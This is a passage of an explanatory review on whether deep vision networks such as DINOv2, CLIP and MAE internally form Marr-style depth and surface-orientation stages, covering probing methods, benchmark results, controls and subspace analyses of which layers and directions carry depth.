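# Whether depth and surface-orientation stages can be identified in vision networks without explicit rules

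## Staged theories of vision and what they would predict inside a network

Staged theories of vision hold that a visual system builds a series of internal representations, each describing the scene in more useful terms than the last. An eye or a camera receives only a flat pattern of light, and many arrangements of surfaces could produce the same pattern, so according to these theories the system has to recover the layout of the scene in steps. The best-known staged theory comes from David Marr, who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s. Its middle stage describes how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces.

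Deep neural networks now perform many of the visual tasks that Marr wanted to explain. They learn from large collections of images, and engineers do not build in Marr's stages or any rules for passing between them. A network might still form something like the middle stage by itself. Experiments can test whether any network does, but researchers must first work out what such a stage would look like inside a network, which is not obvious.

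### Marr's three stages

Much of the theory rests on the idea that a representation "makes certain information explicit", as Marr (1977) put it in *Representing Visual Information*. A person can work out the depth of each step from a photograph of a staircase, but none of the photograph's pixel values is a depth. A representation makes depth explicit if later processes can read the depth without working it out again.

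The full theory appeared in Marr's *Vision* (1982), published after his death. Its first stage, the primal sketch, records where brightness changes in the image, in the form of edges, blobs and line endings, and how these group into larger patterns. It does not yet describe the world, so an edge may be the rim of a table or a shadow across the table. The sketch records positions on the retina, which makes it viewer-centred.

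The next stage, the 2.5D sketch, makes explicit the orientation and rough depth of visible surfaces, and the contours where depth or orientation changes abruptly. It is also viewer-centred, so depth is measured from the viewer and orientation is relative to the line of sight. When a viewer looks at a cup, the sketch contains nothing about the back of the cup, and it changes as the viewer walks around.

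Only the 3D model is object-centred. It describes a shape by the shape's own axes and the volumes around them. A human figure has one main axis, which breaks down into axes for the torso, head and limbs, and an arm breaks down further into upper arm, forearm and hand. Ideally the description is the same from every viewpoint, which makes it useful for recognition.

Marr argued that vision describes surfaces before it recognizes objects because surfaces reflect the light, so an image carries information about them. A system can describe surfaces before it knows whether they belong to a horse or a tree. Many of his contemporaries disagreed and wrote programs that used knowledge of particular scenes from the start, for instance that a black blob at desk level is probably a telephone. Contrary evidence from the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's patients impressed Marr. Some with damage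 to the left parietal lobe could not name an object or state its use, yet could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle.

Marr also had a practical reason for proposing a common surface description, since different visual cues provide different quantities. Stereo vision and motion mostly give changes in depth, shading gives orientation, and one object hiding part of another gives a jump in depth. Marr proposed that the visual system combines these in the 2.5D sketch. Most of the networks researchers have examined learn from single still images, without the stereo and motion cues he considered the most direct, so his theory gives less reason to expect a 2.5D sketch in them than in a person.

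Marr was unsure whether the 2.5D sketch exists even in people, writing that "we know very little about it or even whether it in fact exists". Researchers have since questioned the 3D model more than the sketch. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Marr's book, his former student Shimon Ullman noted that later work had challenged the model's central role, and that computer vision had turned to recognising objects by their possible appearances. A network may therefore recognise cups well without having a 3D model of a cup.

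### Depth maps and surface normals

Depth and surface orientation, the two main quantities in the 2.5D sketch, have standard mathematical representations. A depth map gives the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. A normal map gives the surface normal at each pixel, which is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface at that point.

Suppose that the depth at image position (x, y) is z(x, y). Suppose also that the projection is parallel, meaning that light reaches the camera along parallel lines, so that x and y in the image are also x and y in the scene. A small step along the surface in the x direction then points along (1, 0, ∂z/∂x), and a small step in the y direction points along (0, 1, ∂z/∂y). The normal must be perpendicular to both, and their cross product gives it:

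n = (−∂z/∂x, −∂z/∂y, 1) / √(1 + (∂z/∂x)² + (∂z/∂y)²)

The square root scales the vector to length 1. Betke (2024) uses the same form in lecture notes on recovering shape from shading. Others, including Quéau, Durou and Aujol (2017) in *Normal Integration*, reverse all three signs so that the vector points toward the camera. The choice of sign does not affect anything below.

Suppose a wall recedes to the right, with depth z = 4 + 0.75x in metres. At x = 0, 1 and 2, its depth is 4, 4.75 and 5.5 metres. The slope is 0.75 in x and zero in y, which gives the normal vector (−0.75, 0, 1). Dividing by its length, 1.25, gives the unit normal (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which is the same at every point on the wall. Marr described orientation by two angles: slant, the angle by which a surface dips away from the frontal plane, and tilt, the direction of the dip. This wall has a slant of about 37 degrees, the angle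 whose tangent is 0.75, and a horizontal tilt.

If the wall is moved back by ten metres, so that z = 14 + 0.75x, every entry in the depth map changes, and the depths at the same three positions become 14, 14.75 and 15.5 metres. Adding a constant does not change the slopes, so the normal is still (−0.6, 0, 0.8). A normal map therefore cannot distinguish the near wall from the far one. A single depth value also does not determine orientation. A wall that squarely faces the camera at 4 metres has the same depth at x = 0 as the original slanted wall, but its normal is (0, 0, 1).

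Surface normals can be computed from a complete and exact depth map by differentiation. Recovering depth from normals requires integration, and Quéau and colleagues show that this recovers depth only up to an added constant under parallel projection. Under perspective projection, depth is recovered only up to a scale factor, so a doll's room close to the lens can have the same normal map as a full-sized room farther away. Integration also can't continue across a break in the surface, so the normals of a cup and of the wall behind it don't determine the distance between them.

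This complicates any search for both quantities in a network. If a researcher can read out normals, the network may have computed them, or it may hold only depth, and the readout method may derive the normals by comparing neighbouring points. Marr similarly asked whether the human visual system stores depth, orientation or both. He thought that it stores depth at least roughly. His main evidence was that people can take in only a limited range of stereo depths at once, which would be hard to explain if the visual system stored orientation alone. There is still reason to treat the two as separate targets, because estimating them from an image draws on different visual cues, as El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, a comparison of ten large vision networks.

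### What a vision network contains and how it learns

A deep network consists of layers of simple numerical operations. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the results of earlier ones, and the last layer gives an output such as a label. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations. Any intermediate representation, meaning an internal state that stands for some property of the scene, must be in these activations. Training adjusts the numbers inside the operations, called weights, in small steps to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how far the output is from its target. In end-to-end training, the loss applies to the output, and nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent.

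The convolutional network, one of two common designs, slides small filters across the image, so each early unit responds to one small neighbourhood and units in later layers cover wider areas. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, trace this design to models of the visual cortex in which early cells respond to something like local edges, while later cells respond to more specific patterns and depend less on position.

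*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has much less spatial structure built in. It cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, one item in the sequence that a transformer processes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. The network turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the base model, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. In each of the twelve layers, an attention step lets every token draw information from every other token, however far apart they are in the image, and a small network then processes each token separately. One layer's activations for one image therefore come to about 150,000 numbers. These are still arranged by patch, so researchers can try to read a map from them.

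Each step in a transformer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so information from the third layer can still be present in the tenth, alongside whatever the layers between have added. Marr's sketches are distinct descriptions, each built from an earlier one, and the transformer architecture does not enforce such a division.

The training objective also affects what a network learns to represent, and five objectives recur in this research. In classification, the network learns to give each image its correct label from a fixed list. Image-text matching, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, trains one network on images and another on captions so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors.

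Self-distillation needs neither labels nor captions. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same picture. Each copy turns its crop into a set of probabilities over learned, unnamed categories. The loss is −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and it is small when the student assigns high probability where the teacher does. Training adjusts the student directly, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A second loss trains the student to match the teacher's output for some patches hidden from the student.

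*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which learns by masked reconstruction. It hides a large share of an image's patches, for example 75 per cent, and learns to fill in the missing pixels from the rest. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn by denoising. The training procedure adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to remove it, usually guided by a caption. After training, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture.

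None of these five objectives compares anything in the network with a measured distance or a surface normal. Of the ten models that El Banani and colleagues compared, only MiDaS learned from depth data. DINOv2 received no depth values, but the choice of its training images favoured the kinds of scene on which researchers later test for depth. To assemble the 142 million images, Oquab and colleagues searched the web for pictures resembling those in existing datasets, including depth-estimation datasets of streets and indoor rooms. About 2 per cent of the final collection came in through the depth datasets.

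A network could still benefit from representing depth. Filling in a hidden patch of tiled floor is easier for a network that represents how the floor recedes, though a network might also do tolerably well using colour and texture alone. The training objective doesn't determine which method a network uses, so researchers have to examine its internal representations to find out.

### Two questions, and four tests for a stage

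Whether a network has depth and surface-orientation stages is a separate question from whether it represents the steps between them as rules. A network has the stages if it passes through activations that represent depth and surface orientation on its way from image to output. An explicit rule is a statement that a system stores and consults when it acts. An embodied rule is a regularity that the system follows because of its wiring, without storing a statement of it.

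A system can compute depth and then surface normals without storing an explicit rule for the step between them. A program can store the instruction "subtract neighbouring depths" and look it up each time, while a network's weights can have the same effect although the instruction appears nowhere in the network. Both systems produce a depth map and then a normal map. A system can also store explicit rules without having these stages. The programs that Marr criticised came close to this, since they held explicit knowledge about telephones and desks but formed no general description of surfaces.

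The literature tends to treat representational stages and explicit rules as a package. In the encyclopedia article *Vision*, the philosopher Frances Egan characterises models such as Marr's as "rule-governed operations defined over representations" and contrasts them with networks that represent information by patterns of activation. On that description, both kinds of model have representations, but they differ in their operations. The word "rule" also has more than one meaning. Yuille and Kersten call a neural network a decision rule, meaning the whole function from image to answer, which is fixed by the weights but not written out in any part of the network. Philosophers dispute whether a staged theory needs its transitions to be explicit rules, but a search for the states can begin before that is settled.

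Such a search can apply four tests, each of which adds to the case for a stage. The weakest is whether a probe, a small separate model, can predict depth or normals from the network's activations. Researchers freeze the network (hold its weights fixed) and train only the probe. Success shows that the information is available but shows little about its form, because a powerful enough probe could also extract depth from the pixels.

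A stage should also be separable from other content. Researchers should be able to find a layer, a set of units or a subspace (a limited set of the directions in which the activations can vary) that carries depth, and to read or change it largely independently of the rest. For the slanted wall, they should find a part of the activations that changes as the distance increases from 4 to 14 metres, while the parts that carry the wall's orientation and colour stay nearly the same.

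Marr's theory also predicts an order in which edges and groupings become readable first, then viewer-centred depth and orientation, and finally object-centred shape. Researchers have searched networks for this sequence. They can also test for the change from viewer-centred to object-centred coordinates by turning a cup on the spot, which should alter the middle representation but leave the late one mostly unchanged. Because a transformer keeps adding to the same vectors, the layer where a property first becomes readable may not be the layer where it is most readable.

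The most demanding test is whether the network uses the property. This requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check the network's output. If they increase the wall distance that the activations seem to represent, an image generator should draw the wall farther away. A classifier's result can be harder to interpret because "wall" is the correct label at either distance, so an unchanged answer would not show that the network does not use depth. Passing this test also does not guarantee that the stages occur in the right order. A network might compute depth only after identifying the object and still use it, in which case it would not have Marr's second stage.

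## Reading depth and surface orientation out of frozen networks

Most of what researchers know about depth and surface orientation in vision networks comes from the weakest of these tests, the probe. Researchers can probe networks of almost any design or training and compare the scores across dozens of them. But the scores are easy to misread, because the probe is itself a trained model and may compute some of what researchers credit to the network.

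### How probing works

A researcher first needs photographs with known depth. A common source is NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that measures distance as well as colour. The researcher runs each photograph through the frozen network and saves the activations of a layer. In a vision transformer, this gives one vector per patch, which the researcher pairs with the patch's average measured depth. The researcher then trains the probe to predict depth from the vectors on one set of photographs and tests it on a separate set.

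The simplest probe is linear. It predicts the depth of patch i as

d̂ᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

where hᵢ is the patch's activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that make the average of (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)² as small as possible, where dᵢ is the measured depth. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used a probe of this kind on a base-size vision transformer. Its vectors have 768 numbers, so the probe had only 769 adjustable values. For surface normals, a linear probe needs three weighted sums, one per component, and the researcher scales the result to length 1. A nonlinear probe adds layers of its own between the activations and the prediction, which lets it combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

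For depth, researchers usually report the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the threshold accuracy. The RMSE is √((1/N) Σ (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)²) over N pixels, where d̂ is the predicted depth and d is the true depth. Threshold accuracy is the share of pixels where the larger of d̂/d and d/d̂ is below 1.25. A half-metre error fails this threshold for a cup one metre away and passes it for a wall nine metres away, but adds the same amount to the RMSE in both cases. For normals, the angular error is arccos(n̂ · n), the angle between the predicted and true normals. Researchers report its RMSE, or the share of pixels where it is below a limit such as 11.25 degrees.

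The slanted wall described earlier has depths of 4, 4.75 and 5.5 metres at three points. If a probe predicts 4.4, 4.75 and 7 metres, its RMSE is about 0.90 metres. Its threshold accuracy is two thirds, because the ratio at the third point, 7/5.5 or about 1.27, is over the threshold. If another probe predicts that the wall squarely faces the camera, with normal (0, 0, 1), its angular error is 37 degrees at every point.

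### Ten networks and one probe

El Banani and colleagues set the protocol that much later work follows. They trained the same kind of nonlinear probe on each of their ten networks. The probe takes activations from several points in the network (after layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 in a base transformer), merges them and predicts a whole map. For depth, it divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins, assigns each bin a probability and takes the probability-weighted average of the bin centres. Besides NYUv2, they used NAVI, a dataset of 36 objects in many poses and settings. They rescaled the depth of each NAVI object to run from 0 to 1, because probes that had to predict an object's distance in metres learned its average distance and missed its shape.

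These are the scores of El Banani and colleagues on NYUv2, in order of threshold accuracy for depth:

| Network | Training objective | Depth: threshold accuracy | Depth: RMSE | Normals within 11.25° | Normals: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 93.4% | 0.33 m | 62.0% | 22.4° |
| DeiT III | classification | 86.9% | 0.42 m | 39.6% | 29.4° |
| iBOT | self-distillation with hidden patches | 83.9% | 0.46 m | 52.6% | 26.9° |
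| Stable Diffusion | denoising | 82.6% | 0.48 m | 58.3% | 24.7° |
| DINO | self-distillation | 80.4% | 0.51 m | 49.1% | 28.4° |
| MiDaS | depth estimation | 78.7% | 0.53 m | 49.6% | 28.5° |
| SAM | outlining objects | 75.6% | 0.57 m | 46.4% | 26.9° |
| MAE | masked reconstruction | 67.9% | 0.66 m | 44.6% | 30.3° |
| SigLIP | image-text matching | 63.8% | 0.72 m | 30.7% | 35.0° |
| CLIP | image-text matching | 52.1% | 0.95 m | 28.9% | 35.3° |

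DINOv2 came first on both depth and surface orientation, on both datasets. It had some advantage, because NYUv2 was among the datasets that guided the choice of its training images. El Banani and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion as a close second overall. That holds for indoor normals, but DeiT III and iBOT beat it on indoor depth. MiDaS, which had trained on depth, came only sixth on depth, so the score does not simply measure how much a network has learned about depth.

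CLIP and MAE gave blurred depth maps that seemed to reflect little more than rules of thumb, such as that floor pixels are close. Image-text matching does not fully explain CLIP's result, because a convolutional version reached 78.1 per cent on depth, against 52.5 per cent for a transformer trained on the same captioned images.

Networks that did well on depth also tended to do well on normals, with correlations above 0.82 between all the single-image tasks. The link was much weaker within a single network. El Banani and colleagues found that DINOv2's depth and normal errors on NYUv2 had a correlation of 0.37 across images and only 0.13 across pixels. This is only weak evidence that the network holds depth and orientation separately. A probe that worked out normals from a depth map inside the network might be expected to get both wrong in the same places, but a map that puts a whole wall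 one metre too far away has a large depth error and no error in its normals.

El Banani and colleagues also tested whether the activations for a point on a surface stay similar when the camera moves. Without using a probe, they took patches from one photograph, found the patches with the most similar activations in another photograph of the same object, and checked whether each pair showed the same point. Of the matches from DINOv2's last layer, 91 per cent were correct when the view changed by up to 30 degrees, but only 32 per cent were correct when it changed by 90 to 120 degrees. Between the same two ranges, the accuracy of matches from one of Stable Diffusion's middle layers fell from 91 to 11 per cent, and these matches often paired one chair leg with another.

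Marr's 2.5D sketch would also change as the viewer moved, so this failure fits a viewer-centred stage better than an object-centred one. It does not rule out an object-centred representation, because the matching procedure compares whole activation vectors, and large changes in most of a vector could hide a part that stays constant.

### Training objectives and simpler questions

The ten networks differ in both their training images and their objectives, so it is hard to say what caused the differences in score. Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*. They used the same type of probe as El Banani and colleagues on 22 self-supervised networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Their eight tasks correspond roughly to Marr's middle stage. Four involved estimating depth or surface normals, for scenes or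 for single objects, and the others covered matching points across views, separating objects from their background and judging how similar two images are.

Networks that were better at recognising objects were generally better at these tasks too, but the relationship varied. Recognition accuracy accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in how well networks separated objects from backgrounds, but much less of the variation in their scene-normal scores. Among networks trained to give similar vectors to two versions of the same picture, newer methods had gained more than 10 per cent in recognition accuracy while their depth and normal scores fell.

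MAE again did poorly. MaskFeat, which also learns by filling in hidden patches, had the best score for scene normals. MAE predicts the missing pixels, whereas MaskFeat predicts a summary of the edge directions in each missing patch, and Chen, Marks and Cheng attribute its success to this difference. Because a summary of edges resembles part of Marr's primal sketch, the result is weak evidence, from only two networks, that learning the first stage helps with the second.

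Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, asked simpler questions about a wider range of properties. Each question is about two regions of a photograph, A and B, for example whether A is farther away than B or whether they lie on perpendicular planes. They averaged the activations in each region to get two vectors, v_A and v_B, and gave a linear classifier the difference v_A − v_B, or its absolute value where the order of the regions does not matter. They chose the layer that worked best on one set of photographs and tested it on another. The score is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50.

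DINOv2 scored 99.7 on depth order and Stable Diffusion scored 99.6. On perpendicular planes, the question closest to surface orientation, they scored 82.1 and 86.0. Both also scored lower on whether two regions were made of the same material and whether two visible pieces belonged to one partly hidden object.

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 99.2 on depth order, even though CLIP came last in the earlier comparison. This is partly because the question was much easier. Zhan and colleagues used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and a rough rule such as "lower in the picture means nearer" might settle many of these. They also tested a much larger network. On perpendicular planes, where such a rule helps less, OpenCLIP scored only 71.8. It seems that the rough order of surfaces can be read from CLIP-type networks, but that a detailed depth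 map cannot be read from most of those with a transformer design.

### Video models and camera motion

Networks that learn from video have access to motion, one of Marr's most direct cues. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) probed several video generators and V-JEPA, a self-supervised video network. The probe took the activations for four frames of a video and predicted a depth map for each frame, the camera's position and direction, and the 3D position of every visible point in coordinates fixed to the first frame. The reference values came from VGGT, a 3D reconstruction network, rather than a depth sensor.

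On videos of single objects, the best video generator, WAN2.1-14B, did about as well as Fast3R, a network that had learned to predict 3D points directly. The average depth error was 0.151 for WAN2.1-14B, 0.145 for Fast3R and 0.209 for DINOv2, which processed each frame on its own. These errors are not in metres because Huang and colleagues rescaled every scene. On larger scenes of a kind Fast3R had not trained on, the errors were 0.323 for WAN2.1-14B, 0.514 for Fast3R and 0.534 for DINOv2.

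Video training seems to help most with keeping the layout consistent from frame to frame. V-JEPA's depth maps were slightly worse than DINOv2's on both datasets, but its 3D positions were clearly better on both. Those positions are relative to the camera in the first frame, so they are still viewer-centred and do not amount to Marr's object-centred 3D model.

Keeping a stable description of a room while moving through it also requires information about the movement. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, asked whether the change in a network's activations between two frames reveals how the camera moved. They described the movement by six numbers, three for translation and three for rotation, and tried to predict them with a linear probe:

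ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

Here ΔP is the movement, z₁ and z₂ are the activation vectors of the two frames, and W is a matrix of weights. R² measures the accuracy of the predictions and is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average, and negative if they are worse. No network did well, and DINOv2 scored −0.28.

Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues then passed each vector through a small trained network, φ, before subtracting, so that ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₂) − φ(z₁)). With this step, DINOv2 reached an R² of about 0.65, averaged over three favourable rooms from the ScanNet dataset, while the R² for raw pixels stayed strongly negative. Across all 707 ScanNet scenes they tested, R² was above zero in 31 per cent and above 0.3 in only 3 per cent.

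Rotation was easier to recover than translation because recovering translation requires some information about depth. When a camera turns, how far a point shifts in the image does not depend on its distance, but when the camera moves sideways, the shift is proportional to 1/Z, where Z is depth, so a nearby cup shifts more than the wall behind it. Doubling both the movement and every distance in the scene would give the same images, so the size of the movement can be recovered only with some knowledge of how large things usually are.

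### What a successful probe shows

An image already contains all the information about its scene that any later layer can have. With the weights frozen, a layer's activations h are a function of the image x, so h = f(x). If a probe g reads depth from the activations, then g(f(x)) is a function of the pixels with exactly the same output. Without any limit on the probe, the pixels must therefore do at least as well as the activations:

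min_g E[(g(x) − d)²] ≤ min_g E[(g(h) − d)²]

where E is the average over images and the minimum is over all possible probes. The inequality can reverse if only linear probes count, because g(f(x)) is usually not linear even when g is. A linear probe may fail on the pixels of a staircase and succeed on a middle layer's activations.

A successful probe is therefore evidence that the network has changed the format of the information, not that it has added any. Probes can still be used to look for Marr's stages, since making depth explicit, in his sense, is itself a change of format. But the result then depends on how much computation the probe itself performs.

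A powerful probe might itself compute depth from simpler cues in the activations. The probe in *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), adapted from the one El Banani and colleagues used, has 41.8 million adjustable values, about half as many as a base-size vision transformer. *DepthCues* (2024) lists six depth cues available in a single image: light and shadow, occlusion, size, texture gradient, height in the picture and perspective. A network could represent several of these without combining them into a depth map, and the probe could learn to combine them from its own labelled examples.

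The same worry applies to probes of single objects. In *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) studied networks trained only to name objects and draw flat boxes around them. A two-layer probe of these networks estimated the distance of objects at least as accurately as Depth Anything 2, a network built for depth estimation but not trained on the test dataset. The detectors may represent distance, or the probe may have inferred it from what an object is and how large it appears, which a detector has to represent anyway. A car that appears small, for example, is probably far away.

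Huang and colleagues could partly measure how much their probe computed by testing it on DINOv2, which processed each frame separately. DINOv2's activations could not have placed points from different frames in shared coordinates, so any success at that had to come from the probe, which has four attention blocks. On videos of single objects, the error in 3D position was 0.559 with DINOv2 and 0.485 with CogVideoX, an older video generator. The probe may therefore account for much of CogVideoX's result. The error with WAN2.1-14B was 0.284, which is much harder to attribute to the probe.

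### Controls and their limits

A common control is to repeat the experiment on an untrained network with random weights. Sanghavi did this for a transformer trained on classification, again with NYUv2. The linear probe's average error was 0.875 metres with the trained network and about 1.07 metres with the untrained one, so only the difference of roughly 20 centimetres reflects anything the network learned. The untrained network still did better than a constant guess, probably because its activations carry each patch's position, and surfaces near the bottom of an indoor photograph tend to be closer to the camera.

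Random baselines can also change how we interpret a result that looks positive. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues used their method to predict the activations that would follow a given camera movement, then picked the frame with the closest match. This was better than staying at the starting frame in 58 to 68 per cent of rooms that were new to the trained φ, but the figure for random versions of φ was 42 to 81 per cent. The trained version did clearly better than the random ones only after the researchers refitted the linear step in each new room, when it succeeded in 87 to 97 per cent of rooms, against 6 to 42 per cent.

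A gain over an untrained network shows that training made depth easier to read. But the trained network may represent something correlated with depth, such as the kind of object in each patch, rather than depth itself. The comparison can't separate these possibilities because an untrained network represents neither. El Banani and colleagues published no scores for an untrained network, so their results don't show how much of each score comes from image position and the probe.

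Control tasks address a different problem: a probe may memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019 for language models. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, its success on the real task means less. Some vision researchers shuffle the real labels instead. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen image networks and compared each score with those from 1,000 random shuffles. This guards against lucky scores, but not against a probe that computes depth for itself. No probe can predict shuffled depths, so one strong enough to work out depth from raw pixels would pass easily.

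The most direct remedy is to limit the probe. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports depth results for a small version of DINOv2, using a probe that has no hidden layers and scores each of 256 depth bins by a weighted sum. Trained on only 795 photographs from NYUv2, the probe reached a threshold accuracy of 77 per cent. El Banani and colleagues had obtained 52 per cent from a larger CLIP network, using a far more powerful probe and about 24,000 training photographs. The two set-ups are not identical, but the larger network, stronger probe and additional training data should all have favoured CLIP, so the probe can hardly be responsible for DINOv2's lead.

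El Banani and colleagues chose not to require a linear probe. They argued that it makes sense to expect a network to separate categories linearly, but that there is no clear reason for it to encode 3D properties that way, or in a single layer. A simple case supports them. Suppose a network represents 1/depth perfectly. For surfaces at 1, 2 and 4 metres, the activation would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the best linear probe for depth would put the surfaces at about 0.8, 2.6 and 3.6 metres. The network would seem to represent depth poorly, although any later layer could use its representation. But a probe that merges four layers cannot show that depth is in any one of them. Researchers have not agreed on when a probe becomes too powerful, and the camera-motion results depend heavily on the limit they choose.

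Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, instead built a model of the rival explanation and tested it alongside the networks. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and moved the camera around them, adjusting each view so that the centres of the spheres stayed at the same pixels. On the usual kind of test, a linear probe on each of eight large frozen vision networks predicted the viewing direction to within a few degrees. A small separate network did equally well using only a few measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

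When Ding moved the camera beyond the range of positions used to train the probes, the rival network's error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. The error stayed between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the eight vision networks and was 22 degrees for the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3. The seven included CLIP and MAE, which had done badly on depth, so a poor depth score does not mean that a network has no readable 3D information. Ding's scenes are artificial and the test concerns viewing direction, but a similar test for depth could train a probe on near surfaces and try it on far ones.

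Even a probe that passes this kind of test may detect information that does not control the output. In PixArt-α, an image generator, Ding found a plane in the activations that encoded the viewing direction. Editing the activations within that plane during generation changed the objects in the pictures but not the viewpoint.

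## Which layers and directions carry depth and surface orientation

A probe's score measures how well depth can be read from a network, but not where the network represents it. To look for a separable stage, researchers compare layers and search within them for the directions in activation space that carry depth.

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines which layers and directions carry depth and surface orientation in large versions of DINOv2, MAE and iBOT. Each model has 24 layers, and every layer represents each patch with 1,024 numbers.

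### How much work the probe has to do

Zhou and colleagues first joined the activations from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 into one vector of 4,096 numbers per patch. They then trained a linear, a pointwise and a spatial probe to predict depth on NYUv2. The pointwise probe added a nonlinear hidden layer but still handled each patch separately, while the spatial probe could also combine information from different patches. These are the threshold accuracies:

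| Network | Linear probe | Pointwise probe | Spatial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.57% | 93.25% | 94.83% |
| iBOT | 81.98% | 83.76% | 85.24% |
| MAE | 60.33% | 63.90% | 70.22% |

If the pointwise probe outperforms the linear one, a patch's activations contain depth information that a weighted sum cannot extract, as when a network represents 1/depth. If the spatial probe does better still, some information about a patch's depth is in other patches' activations. For DINOv2, both gaps are under 2 percentage points. For MAE, they are 3.6 and 6.3 points, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that masked reconstruction spreads depth information across patches.

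However, the extra 6.3 points may come from the spatial probe's own computation, for example if it calculates depth from how edges in neighbouring patches converge. The format of the information also accounts for little of MAE's low score, since MAE is 31 points behind DINOv2 with the linear probe and still 25 points behind with the spatial one.

### The directions behind a prediction

The next step was to find out which directions the linear probe used. The probe has 256 outputs, one for each depth bin, so its weights form a matrix W with 256 rows and 4,096 columns. Singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as

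W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space. The diagonal of Σ lists how strongly the probe responds to each direction, from strongest to weakest. The probe ignores anything perpendicular to all of them. Zhou and colleagues kept only the part of each activation vector h that lies along the top k directions,

h̃ = V_k V_kᵀ h

and fed h̃ to the same probe without retraining it. If the predictions stay accurate, those k directions contain nearly everything that the probe needs.

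Suppose a patch has only three activations and a probe predicts the depth at two points, one on the left and one on the right:

left = 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 0.5h₃

right = 3h₁ + 4h₂ + 0.5h₃

For the slanted wall from earlier, let h = (0.125, 1, 0.75). The probe then gives the correct depths of 4 and 4.75 metres. Its strongest direction is v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a singular value of about 7.1, and its other direction is v₂ = (0, 0, 1), with a singular value of about 0.7.

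Keeping only the strongest direction means multiplying v₁ by h · v₁ = 0.875, which gives h̃ = (0.525, 0.7, 0). The probe then predicts 4.375 metres at both points. The predicted wall is at the right average distance but has no slant, because the slant depended on the weaker direction.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with two controls. The first kept k random directions instead of the probe's own. In the example, keeping only (1, 0, 0) gives 0.375 metres at both points. The second used the residual, h − h̃, what remains after removing the top k directions. Here the residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.75), and the probe predicts −0.375 and 0.375 metres, which are useless as distances.

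In the real networks, both controls stayed below 18 per cent threshold accuracy, and the probe's own directions did far better. MAE reached 98 per cent of its full linear score with 32 of these directions, while DINOv2 needed 64 or more. Since 64 directions are less than 2 per cent of the 4,096 available, a small subspace contains almost all the depth information that a linear probe can read.

The controls don't rule out depth information in other directions. A random set of 64 directions captures on average only 1/64 of the squared length of any vector, so it would almost certainly fail. The residual test removes the directions that the probe depends on most, then applies the same probe to what is left. In the example, the first entry of the residual is −0.4. If that entry tended to grow with distance across many photographs, a new probe could learn to predict depth from it. Researchers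 would have to train a new probe on the residual to find out whether the network holds a second copy of the depth information.

Sanghavi's test of a single direction shows how such a procedure can become circular. Sanghavi removed the direction given by a linear probe's own weights from the activations of the classifier described earlier, then measured the same probe's error. The error rose by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction made almost no difference at most layers. Sanghavi concluded that depth was concentrated in one direction.

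But the probe predicts w · h + b, and removing the part of h along w makes w · h zero. The probe then predicts b for every patch, whatever the network represents, so the rise in error measures only how inaccurate that constant prediction is. The error rose by 153 per cent even before the first transformer layer, where the probe had done only slightly better than on an untrained network. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test shows what the probe relies on, not what the network uses. This limit applies to any method that edits only the activations passed to a probe.

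### Whether a small subspace is a good sign

MAE came close to its own best score with fewer directions than DINOv2 did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that MAE represents depth more cleanly. Zhou and colleagues describe DINOv2's depth information as highly compressible, and its predicted depth maps showed a coherent room with only 8 directions. MAE's maps needed at least 64 before basic object boundaries appeared. MAE probably needed fewer directions to approach its best linear score because that score reflects only coarse depth, an explanation Zhou and colleagues also give. A rule such as "lower in the picture means nearer" could fit in a single direction, whereas the outline of a chair against a wall takes more.

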